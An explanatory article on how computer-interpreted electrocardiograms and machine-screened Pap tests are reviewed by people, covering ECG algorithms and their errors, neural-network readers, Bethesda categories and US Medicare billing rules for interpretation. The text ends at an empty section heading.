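# Mandatory human review of computer-read electrocardiograms and Pap tests

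## The two tests, the people who read them and the two kinds of review

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A Pap test examines cells from the cervix, the lower end of the womb, for cancer and for the changes that come before it. Doctors order both in very large numbers. Machines have printed diagnostic statements on ECGs since the early 1970s, and since the mid-1990s laboratories have been able to buy machines that pick out suspicious cells or slides from their Pap tests. A person still reviews the machine's output before the report is final. In the United States, laboratory regulations, payment terms and device labels require this review, but they differ on who must do it and how much that person must examine.

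Both tests are old cases of mandatory human review of a machine's output, but they differ in what the reviewer sees. A physician reviewing a computer-read ECG sees the whole tracing with the machine's conclusion printed on it, while a laboratory worker reviewing a machine-screened Pap slide may see only the cells that the machine selected.

### What each test records

For a standard 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest. The machine combines their voltages into 12 signals, called leads, that show the same heartbeat from different angles. Only eight of the 12 are independent, as Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021) explain in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, a history of the field. A normal beat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, then a sharp QRS complex when the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) activate, then a T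 wave when the ventricles recover.

In *Potential Benefits of a Computer ECG Interpretation System for Primary Care Physicians*, Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) asked the people reading ECGs to report at least the heart rate and rhythm, the overall direction of the electrical activity, and any changes around the T wave, enlargement of the heart's chambers or evidence of a heart attack. They also cited an estimate that about 100 million ECGs were done in the United States in 1983 and that computers processed about 15 percent of them.

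The ECG suits a computer because it is already a signal and many of the rules for reading it are numerical. Macfarlane and Kennedy give the example of an upward spike taller than 1.5 millivolts in one particular lead. A program applies such a rule the same way every time, whereas a cardiologist rereading the same tracing weeks later will sometimes interpret it differently.

Reading a Pap test is a search for rare abnormal cells. A clinician brushes cells from the surface of the cervix and, in the liquid-based version, rinses them into a vial of preservative. The laboratory filters out blood and mucus, lays the cells on a glass slide as a thin round spot and stains them. One spot holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells, according to *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a decision summary from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical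 devices in the United States. An early precancer may show in only a handful of them. Most women who have the test are healthy, so a screener spends most of the day looking at normal cells and has to stay alert for the rare exception. Linder, a physician with a commercial interest as chief medical officer of the imaging company Cytyc, described manual screening as tedious and tiring, which is hard to dispute.

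### Who does the reading

The ordering physician requests the ECG and acts on it. In an emergency department, one doctor usually does both within minutes, often with no heart specialist available. A cardiologist over-reads the ECG later. In an over-read, a physician reads an ECG that already has a computer interpretation and confirms or corrects that interpretation. The over-reader may never have met the patient.

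Technicians, as well as doctors, have done this work. In the early 1970s, the Mayo Clinic reportedly recorded more than 100,000 ECGs a year. Ralph Smith and his colleagues there taught experienced technicians to review the output of an early IBM program, and according to Macfarlane and Kennedy, the technicians eventually over-read the computer's reports on their own.

A cytotechnologist, a laboratory professional trained to screen cells under the microscope, reads the Pap slide, rather than the doctor or nurse who took the sample. Many documents call cytotechnologists cytologists. Abnormal slides go to a pathologist, a physician who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. Federal rules set the qualifications. The physician who supervises a US cytology laboratory needs a state medical licence. A checklist from the CDC, the federal public-health agency, lists more than one way to qualify,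 one of which also requires board certification in both anatomic and clinical pathology.

### One ECG, from patient to final report

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A technician attaches the electrodes and records about ten seconds of heartbeat. The machine measures the waves, runs its diagnostic program and prints a few lines of text above the tracing. No person has interpreted the tracing yet, and the printout is a preliminary report, often marked "unconfirmed".

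The emergency physician looks at the tracing and the computer's text together and decides what to do. Meanwhile the recording goes to the hospital's ECG archive. Hours later, perhaps the next day, a cardiologist acting as over-reader opens it, sees the complete tracing and the computer's wording on one screen, and accepts or changes the wording. The cardiologist's signature makes the report final. Payment terms and hospital rules determine who has to sign.

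The computer interprets the ECG first, the treating doctor acts second and the over-reader reviews it last. Treatment for chest pain can't wait for the over-read, so a wrong preliminary statement can cause harm before the over-read takes place. The treating doctor most needs protection from the computer's mistakes, and may be much less practised at reading ECGs than the cardiologist who signs the over-read.

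### One Pap slide, from patient to final report

A machine also scans a Pap slide before any person looks at it, but it prints no diagnosis. In a laboratory that uses Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System, an image processor scans each stained slide and stores the positions of 22 fields of view, each the area visible at a single microscope position. The cytotechnologist then examines the slide with a motorised microscope that moves from one stored position to the next.

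Linder writes that the cytotechnologist may sign the case out as normal if all the fields look normal. If anything looks abnormal, in the fields or elsewhere, the cytotechnologist screens the entire slide, marks the suspect cells and passes the slide to a pathologist, who makes the diagnosis. The report can include a note on the computer's role. According to the reference site PathologyOutlines, the note should give the instrument, whether it processed the slide successfully, its result, and whether anyone carried out additional manual screening.

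A newer system, Genius, replaces the microscope with a screen. Its algorithm presents a gallery of cell images beside a picture of the whole cell spot. Abnormal cases again go to a pathologist, according to the FDA's summary.

### The Bethesda categories, and who may report a negative

Laboratories report Pap results using the Bethesda System, a standard vocabulary that dates from a 1988 workshop. *The 2001 Bethesda System Terminology* (Apgar, Zoschnick and Wright, 2003) describes the revision that split "atypical" results into the two groups in use today, ASC-US and ASC-H. The 2014 update kept two grades of definite lesion, low and high, despite proposals to add an indeterminate grade between them (Nayar and Kurtycz, 2015). Several categories are named after squamous cells, the flat cells that cover the outer cervix. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer.

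| Category | Full name | Meaning | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILM | Negative for intraepithelial lesion or malignancy | Normal: no precancer or cancer seen | Usually a cytotechnologist |
| ASC-US | Atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance | Minor changes of uncertain meaning | Pathologist |
| LSIL | Low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion | Mild changes from HPV, which often clear without treatment | Pathologist |
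| ASC-H | Atypical squamous cells, cannot exclude HSIL | Uncertain changes that may be high-grade | Pathologist |
| HSIL | High-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion | Precancer that may progress if nobody treats it | Pathologist |
| Carcinoma | Carcinoma | Cancer | Pathologist |

The system also has categories for glandular cells, which line the canal of the cervix. Researchers often add a plus sign to a category, so that "LSIL+" means LSIL or worse.

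As the last column shows, doctors generally do not confirm normal Pap results, though people tend to assume that a doctor confirms every medical test. A woman in the United States can receive a negative report on a slide that no physician has examined. Laboratories do re-examine a sample of their negatives before the reports go out. According to PathologyOutlines' summary of the College of American Pathologists' checklist, the sample must include at least 10 percent of each cytotechnologist's negative cases. But a second cytotechnologist can do that rescreening, and a pathologist is involved only if it turns up an abnormality. Some benign slides also go to a pathologist. New York State's 2005 standard, reproduced in the Wadsworth Center's *CYPA crosswalk 2016* (2016), required a pathologist to review smears with reactive or reparative changes, which are signs of inflammation and healing rather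 than of precancer.

So the required reviewer in cytology is a trained specialist but often not a physician. Physicians review the cases that someone has already found suspicious, so a missed abnormality, which looks like a normal slide, is the case least likely to reach them.

### Confirming a conclusion and judging selected evidence

The cardiologist who reviews a computer-read electrocardiogram has all the data the computer had. The twelve leads fit on a page, and a competent reader can ignore the computer's printed interpretation and read them from scratch. When an error survives review, the evidence of it is on that page, and the cardiologist missed it because they trusted the printed interpretation, hurried, or would have made the same mistake alone.

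The ThinPrep imager, by contrast, selects 22 fields for the cytotechnologist to examine and offers no diagnosis. If the abnormal cells lie outside those fields, the cytotechnologist can't find them by examining the fields, however carefully. This is a selection error. A recognition error occurs when the imager does present the abnormal cells and the cytotechnologist calls them normal. Human review can reduce recognition errors, but it can reduce selection errors only if the reviewer looks beyond the fields the imager picked.

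Linder points out that laboratory staff can screen any slide manually at any time, and Genius keeps the whole image next to its gallery. But the machines save time because the reviewer does not look at everything, so a cytotechnologist who searched every slide in full would defeat the purpose of buying one. Selection errors are also harder to find later than errors in reading an ECG. Anyone can pull an old ECG from the archive and compare the tracing with the signed text, but finding a selection error means searching the rest of a slide that was filed as normal.

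### Accuracy, automation bias and substantive review

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a test or reader calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it calls normal. Neither figure gives the chance that an abnormal result is correct, which also depends on how common the abnormality is. Macfarlane and Kennedy work through an example with 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the abnormality, and a program with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. The program flags 400 of the 500 abnormal cases and 1,900 of the 9,500 normal ones, so only 17.4 percent of its abnormal results are correct. It calls the other 7,700 patients normal and is right about 7,600 of them. A person who reviewed only those normal results would find one error in every 77 cases, so they could easily come to trust the program and would get little practice at catching its mistakes.

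Both measures also need a reference, an independent way of knowing the truth, which is hard to establish for ECGs. The two expert readers in the study by Grauer and colleagues agreed on every finding in only 25 of 115 tracings, though most of their disagreements had no clinical importance. Even when the computer and the expert agree, both can be wrong about the patient. Macfarlane and Kennedy describe a patient with high blood pressure and a thickened heart whose ECG is nonetheless within normal limits. The cardiologist calls the tracing normal, and so does a program built on cardiologists' criteria. An "error" by the computer can therefore mean that its reading differs from what an expert would have written or from what the patient had, and studies that use different references will count different errors.

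Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A physician who would have misread the tracing without the computer shows a lack of skill rather than automation bias. A cytotechnologist who never saw the abnormal cells has not ignored visible evidence against the machine's output; any bias would have come earlier, in the readiness to treat 22 fields as the whole slide.

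In substantive review, the person examines the evidence and would change the result if it were wrong. The second condition is hard to observe because it concerns what the reviewer would have done if the result had been wrong. A careful cardiologist confirms an ECG without changing the computer's wording when the computer is right, but a careless one does the same whether it is right or not. The signature proves that someone took responsibility for the result but shows very little about how carefully they checked it.

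### From the 1950s to 2024

Computer reading of ECGs began in Washington, DC. *The birth of computerized electrocardiography*, a short history from 2007, dates Hubert Pipberger's programme at the Veterans Administration to 1957 and Cesar Caceres's at the National Institutes of Health to 1959. Jenkins writes in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring* that Pipberger's first software only located and measured the waves, and that the diagnostic logic came later. Glasgow Royal Infirmary had a minicomputer reading routine ECGs by about 1971. *Eyewitness to history* (2016) recounts that in the early 1970s Ray Bonner of IBM put his program into a cart that printed the tracing and its interpretation together. Microprocessors then allowed analysis at the bedside, and the Glasgow program went on sale in the early 1980s. By 2021, Macfarlane and Kennedy wrote, most ECG machines on the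 market could offer an interpretation, and researchers had moved on to deep neural networks, which learn from large sets of past recordings instead of following written criteria.

Pap automation reached laboratories later. In September 1995, the FDA approved AutoPap 300QC to select slides for laboratories to re-examine as quality control. It approved PAPNET that November to supplement ordinary screening, and the ThinPrep method of preparing slides in May 1996. The trade magazine In Vivo (1996) noted that none of the three replaced manual screening. AutoPap and PAPNET have since left the market, according to Eurocytology's teaching site, *Cervical Cytology*.

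Their successors scanned each slide before the cytotechnologist looked at it. Southwick's *Giving cytotechs a breather on manual Pap test screening* (October 2002) described two forthcoming systems that would direct the cytotechnologist to no more than two dozen places on a slide. The FDA approved one of them, the ThinPrep Imaging System, in 2003. That system and its rival, FocalPoint GS, became the two in widespread clinical use, according to *Automated screening of Papanicolaou tests*, a literature review. In 2015 Nayar and Kurtycz expected that laboratories would increasingly use the Pap test as a follow-up to a more sensitive test for HPV. The FDA authorised Genius, with its AI-selected gallery, on 31 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*, an entry in a database of device decisions.

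## How a computer reads an ECG and where it goes wrong

A computer program generates the text above a new tracing through a fixed series of calculations. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) documents one such program, 12SL, in unusual detail, including the thresholds behind many of its statements. The program dates from 1980 and is widely used. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), a hospital whose doctors studied the program's errors, reported that at least half of US hospitals and cardiologists used GE's ECG system.

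### From voltages to one representative beat

The machine records all 12 leads at once for ten seconds, measuring each signal at least 500 times a second. Filters then remove signals that don't come from the heart. Mains electricity adds a steady hum, which the software models and subtracts. Breathing and movement make the whole trace drift up and down, and removing that drift is riskier. A crude filter treats a tall QRS complex as drift and distorts the ST segment just after it. Doctors look for a raised ST segment to diagnose heart attacks that need urgent treatment, so this distortion can make a healthy tracing look like an emergency. The 12SL program avoids it by running its filter forwards and then backwards over the full ten seconds.

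A standard printout shows the doctor only 2.5 seconds of each lead, while the program uses all ten seconds. Hospitals can also smooth the printed tracing, but that setting doesn't change the data 12SL analyzes, so muscle tremor that the doctor can't see on the page may still disrupt the analysis. The over-reader therefore has the advantage of seeing all the computer's data only if they open the full recording.

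To find heartbeats, the program first removes any pacemaker spikes. It filters the signal to bring out the QRS complexes, adds up the result across all 12 leads and counts a beat whenever the total crosses a threshold. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds so that it doesn't count the T wave as another beat. It keeps the shape of the first beat as a template, groups later beats that match and starts a new template for any that don't. GE Healthcare calls this step vital because a mistake here makes every later step wrong.

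The program next chooses one beat shape to measure. Among shapes shared by at least three beats, it picks the one that seems to have started highest in the heart's normal conduction system, even if another is more common. It then lines up the beats with that shape and takes the median voltage at each instant. In the guide's example, the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have an average of 26 but a median of 10, so a burst of noise in one beat has little effect. For the same reason, a real change that appears in only one or two of the beats drops out of the median.

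The program marks where the P wave, QRS complex and T wave begin and end on this representative beat. It times the QRS complex from its earliest start in any lead to its latest end in any lead, and the PR interval from the earliest start of the P wave in any lead to the earliest start of the QRS complex. It then measures the height and width of the waves in each lead and applies its rules about the shape of the heartbeat to these measurements.

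### Atrial fibrillation as a worked example

In atrial fibrillation the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting. The tracing loses its regular P waves, and the ventricles beat at irregular intervals. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners for it to prevent strokes, so a computer reading that misses the condition or reports it when it is absent can hurt the patient.

12SL tests for atrial fibrillation late. It first checks for artificial pacing, atrial flutter, an abnormal atrial rhythm, normal (sinus) rhythm and a rhythm from the junction between the upper and lower chambers. Only if none of those fits does it apply two tests for fibrillation, either of which is enough:

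- the gaps between beats follow no organised pattern, the longest and shortest differ by more than 15 percent of the average gap, and the program has found no regular atrial rhythm; or
- the atrial rate is above 400 a minute.

An adult's heartbeats might be 800 milliseconds apart on average, with a shortest gap of 650 and a longest of 950. The difference of 300 milliseconds is 37.5 percent of the average, far above the 15 percent limit. If the program has found a normal P wave at a fixed distance before each beat, it has already classed the rhythm as sinus, and it adds "with sinus arrhythmia", which is usually harmless. If it has missed the P waves, it can label the same beats atrial fibrillation. The diagnosis therefore depends on detecting the P wave, a small bump that may be no taller than the noise around it. To find it, the program subtracts the QRS complex and T wave from two of the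 leads and searches what is left.

The program then adds qualifiers, such as "with rapid ventricular response" when the ventricular rate is above 100. Hospitals can switch on a screening mode that suppresses this and several other statements. Next, the program applies its rules on the shape of the beat, some of which depend on the rhythm. For instance, it does not check for a heart attack if it has classified the rhythm as ventricular pacing. If nobody has entered the patient's age, it treats the patient as an adult. GE Healthcare describes the resulting text as an initial interpretation that a physician may confirm, edit or delete.

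### How the programs compared with cardiologists

In the largest early comparison, *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) ran nine programs on the ECGs of 1,220 people and had eight cardiologists read the same tracings. Doctors had established each person's diagnosis without relying on the ECG. The median program classified 69.7 percent correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3 percent, though the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists.

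The gap was wider for some conditions. The median program detected 58.8 percent of inferior infarcts (heart attacks affecting the underside of the heart), compared with 71.7 percent for the cardiologists. For anterior infarcts, which affect the front of the heart, the figures were 77.1 and 84.9 percent. The cardiologists' misses suggest that some of the disease left no mark on the tracing that an over-reader could find. The study covered only infarcts and enlarged ventricles, so it doesn't show how well the programs read heart rhythm.

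Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, checked computer readings of rhythm on 2,112 randomly selected ECGs against those of two expert over-readers. The computer was right on 1,858 of them, or 88.0 percent. It read 95.0 percent of the sinus rhythms correctly but only 53.5 percent of the others, 192 out of 359. Because 1,753 of the patients were in sinus rhythm, labeling every ECG "sinus rhythm" would have been right 83.0 percent of the time. When the computer got the rhythm wrong, it made another major error on the same ECG more than half the time, as one would expect of a program in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

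The study at NewYork-Presbyterian's Weill Cornell centre covered 4,297 consecutive recordings read by 12SL. Cardiologists revised 13.2 percent of the rhythm statements, or 7.8 percent excluding patients with pacemakers. One cardiologist checked each result, and a second looked only at those where the first disagreed with the computer. A wrong statement that the first cardiologist accepted counted as correct, so the true error rate may have been higher.

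These results are old, and the software has changed since, but a more recent test also found frequent errors. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, used a rule-based Spacelabs machine to record and interpret ECGs from 526 adults with heart complaints. Trained students read the tracings first, and two cardiologists then verified the readings without seeing the computer's text. The machine had misread about 39 percent of the ECGs, with a higher share among people aged 60 or over (46.4 percent) than among younger people (31.7 percent). This doesn't mean that programs have got worse since 2007, because Kraik and colleagues counted mistakes of any kind, including minor ones about the heart's electrical axis, whereas Shah and Rubin counted an ECG as wrong only if the rhythm was wrong.

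### The errors that recur

**Atrial fibrillation.** Most of these errors probably begin with the P wave. Kraik and colleagues show a 78-year-old man whose P waves came unusually long before each beat (first-degree block), which the device reported as atrial fibrillation. The device made the opposite error in a 70-year-old woman who had coarse fibrillation, with waves large enough to pass for P waves. It reported sinus rhythm with two kinds of block. The device used Spacelabs software, not GE's, so GE's 12SL rules can only suggest how those mistakes arose. At Weill Cornell, 12SL labelled 10 percent of the abnormal primary rhythms as normal.

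**Paced rhythms.** Older pacemakers produced large spikes, but modern ones send very small, short pulses. A pulse of 0.2 milliseconds lasts a tenth of the gap between samples taken 500 times a second, so sampling can miss it, and filtering flattens what remains. If the program misses the pulse, it treats the wide beat that follows as the heart's own. This plausibly explains another case from Kraik and colleagues, in which the device described a paced rhythm as left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system. Paced tracings had by far the worst computer readings at Weill Cornell, where cardiologists corrected 258 of 343.

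GE has since built a separate detector that samples 75,000 times a second. GE Healthcare reports that the detector found more than 99 percent of artificial pacing in a 2010 evaluation. The Weill Cornell doctors noted that even when the program registered the pacemaker signal, it sometimes named the wrong rhythm.

**Old infarcts.** A past heart attack often leaves a deep Q wave, which is a downward stroke at the start of the QRS complex, or an abnormally small upward R wave in the chest leads. Misplaced electrodes can imitate or remove these signs, so the program can measure the waves correctly and still be wrong about the patient. GE Healthcare says swapped chest electrodes are a common cause of false anterior infarct readings. It also cites a study of 150 people in which moving the limb electrodes onto the trunk erased about half of the significant Q waves from old inferior infarcts. *Factors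 associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found that infarct statements were among those that physicians at a Los Angeles hospital most often struck out. The physicians removed "anterior infarct" from 44.6 percent of the 12SL reports that contained it.

Limb leads share electrodes, so one misplaced wire spoils several leads. If a technician swaps the two arm wires, a form of lead reversal, lead I turns upside down and the heart's electrical directions appear in mirror image. A normal P wave that points to 50 degrees now seems to point to 130. Under GE's published rule, a P-wave direction above 120 degrees can produce the statement "Unusual P axis, possible ectopic atrial rhythm". A patient with a healthy heart then appears to have a rhythm that starts in the wrong place, unless someone recognises the swap.

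**The QT interval** runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can warn of a dangerous rhythm disturbance. The start is abrupt and easy to find, but the T wave often fades so gradually that locating its end takes judgement. The program must also correct the interval for heart rate, and the result depends on the formula. At 110 beats a minute, a measured QT of 360 milliseconds becomes 487 under Bazett's formula, which 12SL reports by default, and 441 under Fridericia's. GE Healthcare acknowledges the criticism that Bazett's formula is too sensitive at fast rates. Programs also miss long QT intervals. In the Los Angeles study, physicians added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term.

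A device sometimes mistakes a T wave for a QRS complex and reports twice the true heart rate. Kraik and colleagues saw this double counting in their recordings and describe it as familiar from everyday practice. A T wave that is tall and late enough could be counted despite a safeguard like 12SL's 200-millisecond pause.

### Neural networks

A neural-network reader passes the sampled voltages through many layers of small filters, the last of which produces a score. To train it, developers supply thousands of recordings with known outcomes, and the software adjusts the filters until its scores fit those outcomes. The Slovak company Powerful Medical trained its Queen of Hearts network on more than 18,000 ECGs to recognise a blocked coronary artery. It took the outcomes from angiography, which shows the arteries on X-ray. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts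 as a blockage.

Because the network is trained on angiograms rather than on the criteria that cardiologists already know, it may pick up patterns that no one has described. This also makes its conclusions hard to trace. An over-reader who doubts a 12SL report of atrial fibrillation can measure the gaps between beats, look for P waves and find the step that failed. They cannot check a network's score of 0.6 this way. Software can highlight the part of the tracing that most affected the score, but highlighting a T wave does not show what was wrong with it. If the cardiologist has never learned to see the pattern, rereading the ECG is a poor check on the machine. 12SL has combined the two approaches since 2011, using a neural network for acute coronary disease.

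The cut-off matters as much as the network. In the 2025 study *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, a conventional program was right on 57 percent of tracings. It found 95 percent of the abnormal ones but also flagged most of the normal ones. The network was right on 83 percent at its best cut-off, where it found 79 percent of the abnormal tracings. When the researchers lowered the cut-off until the network also found 95 percent, its accuracy fell to 52 percent, slightly below the conventional program's. Much of the network's apparent advantage came from missing more abnormal tracings in return for fewer false alarms.

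### Why a high score can hide missed heart attacks

A blocked coronary artery needs urgent treatment but is rare, even among people who come to hospital with chest pain. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, tested several methods of detecting a blockage on the first ECGs of 24,511 such patients at five Swedish emergency departments. Only 467 of them (1.9 percent) had a blockage that caused a heart attack. The researchers determined who had one from angiograms, blood tests and expert review, almost always without looking at the ECG.

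The study compared Queen of Hearts with the current rule-based Glasgow program and with the standard ST-elevation criteria, applied by computer. The accuracy column below is calculated from the study's results, and the last row is an imaginary program that never reports a blockage.

| Method | Blockages found | Alarms that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 51% | 98.1% |
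| Glasgow program | 32% | 26% | about 97% |
| ST-elevation criteria | 23% | 17% | about 96% |
| Never reports a blockage | 0% | no alarms | 98.1% |

The useless program matches the neural network in overall accuracy and is more accurate than both rule-based methods. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the 24,044 patients without a blockage, and nearly any method gets most of them right. Anyone buying or supervising such a program needs to know how many blockages it finds and how many of its alarms are false.

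The Swedish figures are also worse than most. Ambulance crews had already sent many patients with obvious ST elevation straight to specialist care, so the emergency departments saw the harder cases. Powerful Medical ran the software without knowing the outcomes, but someone affiliated with the company co-wrote the study, so independent replication would be useful.

Results are much better in studies of patients whom doctors already suspected of having a heart attack. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, published in 2026, tested a network on 2,523 Americans for whom doctors had activated the emergency catheterisation team. Of these patients, 82.3 percent had a heart attack with an identifiable culprit artery, and the network flagged 93.8 percent of those heart attacks. That result can't be applied to a waiting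 room where fewer than 2 patients in 100 have a blockage, many of them with subtle tracings.

A network can make fewer mistakes of one kind but more of another. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports that in 2024 a network at an emergency department in Busan, South Korea, found 96.7 percent of ST-elevation heart attacks, while physicians reading alone found 68.3 percent. But the network correctly cleared 75.9 percent of the patients without such a heart attack, compared with 84.5 percent for the physicians. Older software could err in the other direction. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes an earlier test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which a program raised no false alarms but missed 42 of 100 heart attacks. One of the program's most common statements on the tracings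 it missed was "data quality prohibits interpretation".

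## What obliges a physician to confirm an ECG

In the United States, the most detailed rules on interpreting ECGs are about payment. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays a doctor for interpreting an ECG only if the doctor writes a proper report, and at least one private insurer has adopted the same requirement. A doctor who ignores the rule loses a fee of less than ten dollars. The payment rules do not prevent a hospital from keeping the ECG on file with only the computer's text attached.

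### Law, payment and custom

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) lists the ECG services that Medicare covers in National Coverage Determination 20.15, the current version of which is *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004). Medicare covers the review and interpretation of ECGs "only by a physician". It also covers computer analysis, in the same settings and circumstances as other ECG services, so the computer's reading can accompany the physician's but cannot replace it. Medicare does not cover ECGs done for screening or as part of a routine check-up, except for a single examination for new members. The policy therefore gives nobody a financial reason to read any other screening or routine ECG.

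A federal regulation, 42 CFR 415.120, also requires a written report for the hospital's medical record as a condition of Medicare payment for an interpretation (eCFR, *Conditions for payment*). The regulation has the force of law, but its heading and examples concern radiology, and it does not mention ECGs. CMS extends the requirement to ECGs in chapter 13, section 100.1 of its *Claims Processing Manual*, which instructs the contractors that pay Medicare claims. The agency adopted this policy in December 1995 and conceded at the time that its regulations did not explicitly address the change. The American College of Emergency Physicians, whose members stood to gain from the policy, reprints the announcement as *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*.

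These texts set out when Medicare will pay, and none imposes a general duty to have a physician read every ECG. They also leave the choice of physician open. Cardiologists told the agency in 1995 that their training made them better qualified to interpret ECGs. It replied that nothing in the Medicare statute allowed it to reserve the work for board-certified cardiologists, and noted that Congress had set special qualifications where it wanted them, as for mammography. The agency had also considered making hospitals name the doctors who would interpret their emergency tests, but decided its authority to do so was questionable. The federal rules on Pap tests, by contrast, do set special qualifications.

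The other sources of the duty are weaker or more local. GE Healthcare's guide describes the computer's text as an initial interpretation, which limits what the manufacturer promises but does not regulate the doctor. Cardiology societies advise physicians to over-read computer interpretations, but this is a professional standard, not a law. A hospital can make that advice a duty for its own staff through bylaws that set which doctors may sign ECGs and how soon they must do so. An accreditor can then check whether the hospital follows its own policy.

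The requirement that a cardiologist sign an emergency ECG the next morning is largely local. In the 1995 announcement, the agency warned hospitals that Medicare might regard their "official interpretation" as serving only quality control and liability. Medicare would then treat the interpretation as a service to the hospital and consider its cost when setting the hospital's payments, and the physician could not bill for it as patient care.

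### Three codes for one test

American insurers pay doctors using numbered billing codes called CPT codes, three of which cover an ECG with at least 12 leads. The Medicare rates below are national averages for services outside hospitals. They come from the *Kardia 12L Reimbursement Guide 2026* (2026) by AliveCor, which sells portable ECG recorders. The rate for 93010 is the full-service rate minus the rate for the tracing.

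| Code | What it pays for | Medicare rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 93005 | Recording the tracing, without interpretation or report | $7.01 |
| 93010 | Interpretation and report only | about $8.35 |
| 93000 | Tracing, interpretation and report together | $15.36 |

A doctor who records and interprets an ECG in their own office bills code 93000. In a hospital, which provides the staff and equipment, the doctor bills only for the interpretation (93010). Medicare's score for physician work is zero for the tracing alone (93005) and 0.17 for the complete service, so the interpretation accounts for all the physician work. A claim for 93005 alone does not show whether anyone interpreted the ECG.

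Code 93010 covers both the emergency physician's reading at the bedside and the cardiologist's over-read the next day. In 1995 a commenter proposed separate codes for the urgent reading and the over-read, with the payment split equally between them. The agency suggested taking the idea to the panel that maintains the codes. Other commenters wanted to split the existing fee between the two doctors, but the agency thought this unworkable because a payer could not know whether or when a second claim would arrive.

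### Why "ECG normal" does not earn the fee

Medicare pays a separate fee for an "interpretation and report" of an ECG, but not for a "review", which it already covers in its payment for the emergency visit. CMS's example of a review is writing "EKG-normal" in the record. To earn the fee, the doctor must write a complete report like one a specialist would prepare, covering the findings, the relevant clinical issues and any earlier data available for comparison.

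"ECG normal" gives only a conclusion, so another doctor can't tell from it what the rhythm was, whether the tracing helped to explain the patient's chest pain, or whether anything had changed since the last ECG. The comparison can be important because a deep Q wave that was there two years ago suggests an old heart attack, while one that appeared since last week may need urgent attention.

ACEP's *X-Ray*, a billing advice page for emergency physicians updated in June 2024, lists what a report may include: the rhythm, rate, axis and intervals, any abnormal Q waves, ST segments or T waves, and a comparison with earlier tracings. An adequate report might read "Sinus rhythm, 72 a minute; normal axis and intervals; no ST elevation or depression; unchanged from last March; no ECG explanation for chest pain." The doctor can write this in the emergency record instead of on a separate sheet, although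 some Medicare contractors have set stricter standards. One local policy, quoted in Cardiology Coding Alert's *93000 Requires Formal Written Interpretation*, also required the full tracing to be on file.

A doctor may document their review of a test by initialling and dating the report, according to 1995 guidelines quoted in *ekg interpretation*, an AAPC discussion thread for medical billing staff.

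Medicare's "review" is therefore a billing term that doesn't describe how carefully the doctor looked. A cardiologist could study all 12 leads, compare them with three earlier tracings, and still earn no separate fee if she wrote only "ECG normal."

### Signing the computer's report

A computer-read ECG comes to the doctor with a written list of findings. Payers disagree about how much the doctor must add to that list.

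CIGNA Medicare, a contractor that processed Medicare claims, counted the word "agree" or a signature on a computerised report as only a review, according to Cardiology Coding Alert's *Bill Pre-Op EKG Documentation Right*. Another contractor's policy, which a user copied into AAPC's *Medicare Part B Policy Palmetto GBA MAC*, called for a report that was "more than a repetition of a computerized interpretation" and showed the interpreter's "cognitive work".

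In *ECG interpretation*, the private insurer Priority Health gives more practical instructions. A doctor who works from a computer-generated report should record whether they agree with it, which findings they dispute, and anything they have added or corrected. The report must also show that the doctor personally interpreted the ECG, and include a date and a legible signature. The doctor may simply agree with the computer's reading if the report is otherwise complete.

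ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert, a trade newsletter, is more permissive. It warned that payers who follow the CPT guidelines strictly would probably reject a signature with a note of agreement. But it also argued that if a hospital's specialists usually sign the computer's text this way, its emergency physicians should be able to do the same. Under that standard, if a hospital's cardiologists sign with little thought, its other physicians could too. Much of this guidance is undated advice to billing staff, and individual payers may have changed their policies since.

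Medicare treats a junior doctor's interpretation differently from a computer's. Under an older text of 42 CFR 415.180, reproduced as Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, Medicare pays for an interpretation in a teaching hospital if a physician other than a resident (a doctor in specialist training) has performed or reviewed it. A senior doctor can therefore earn the fee by reviewing a resident's interpretation, while CIGNA Medicare would have refused the fee to a doctor who only signed the computer's. One plausible reason is that when a resident interprets the tracing, a doctor has certainly examined it.

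Billing staff should not copy the computer's diagnosis onto a bill before a physician confirms it. AAPC's *Confirm Diagnosis Before You Report It* cites a 2001 Medicare instruction that a physician must confirm a diagnosis based on test results. Coding guidelines at the time required billing staff to rely on the physician's stated diagnosis and not interpret the test themselves. A clerk who saw "atrial fibrillation" on an unconfirmed printout would have had to ask the physician.

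### When Medicare stopped paying separately

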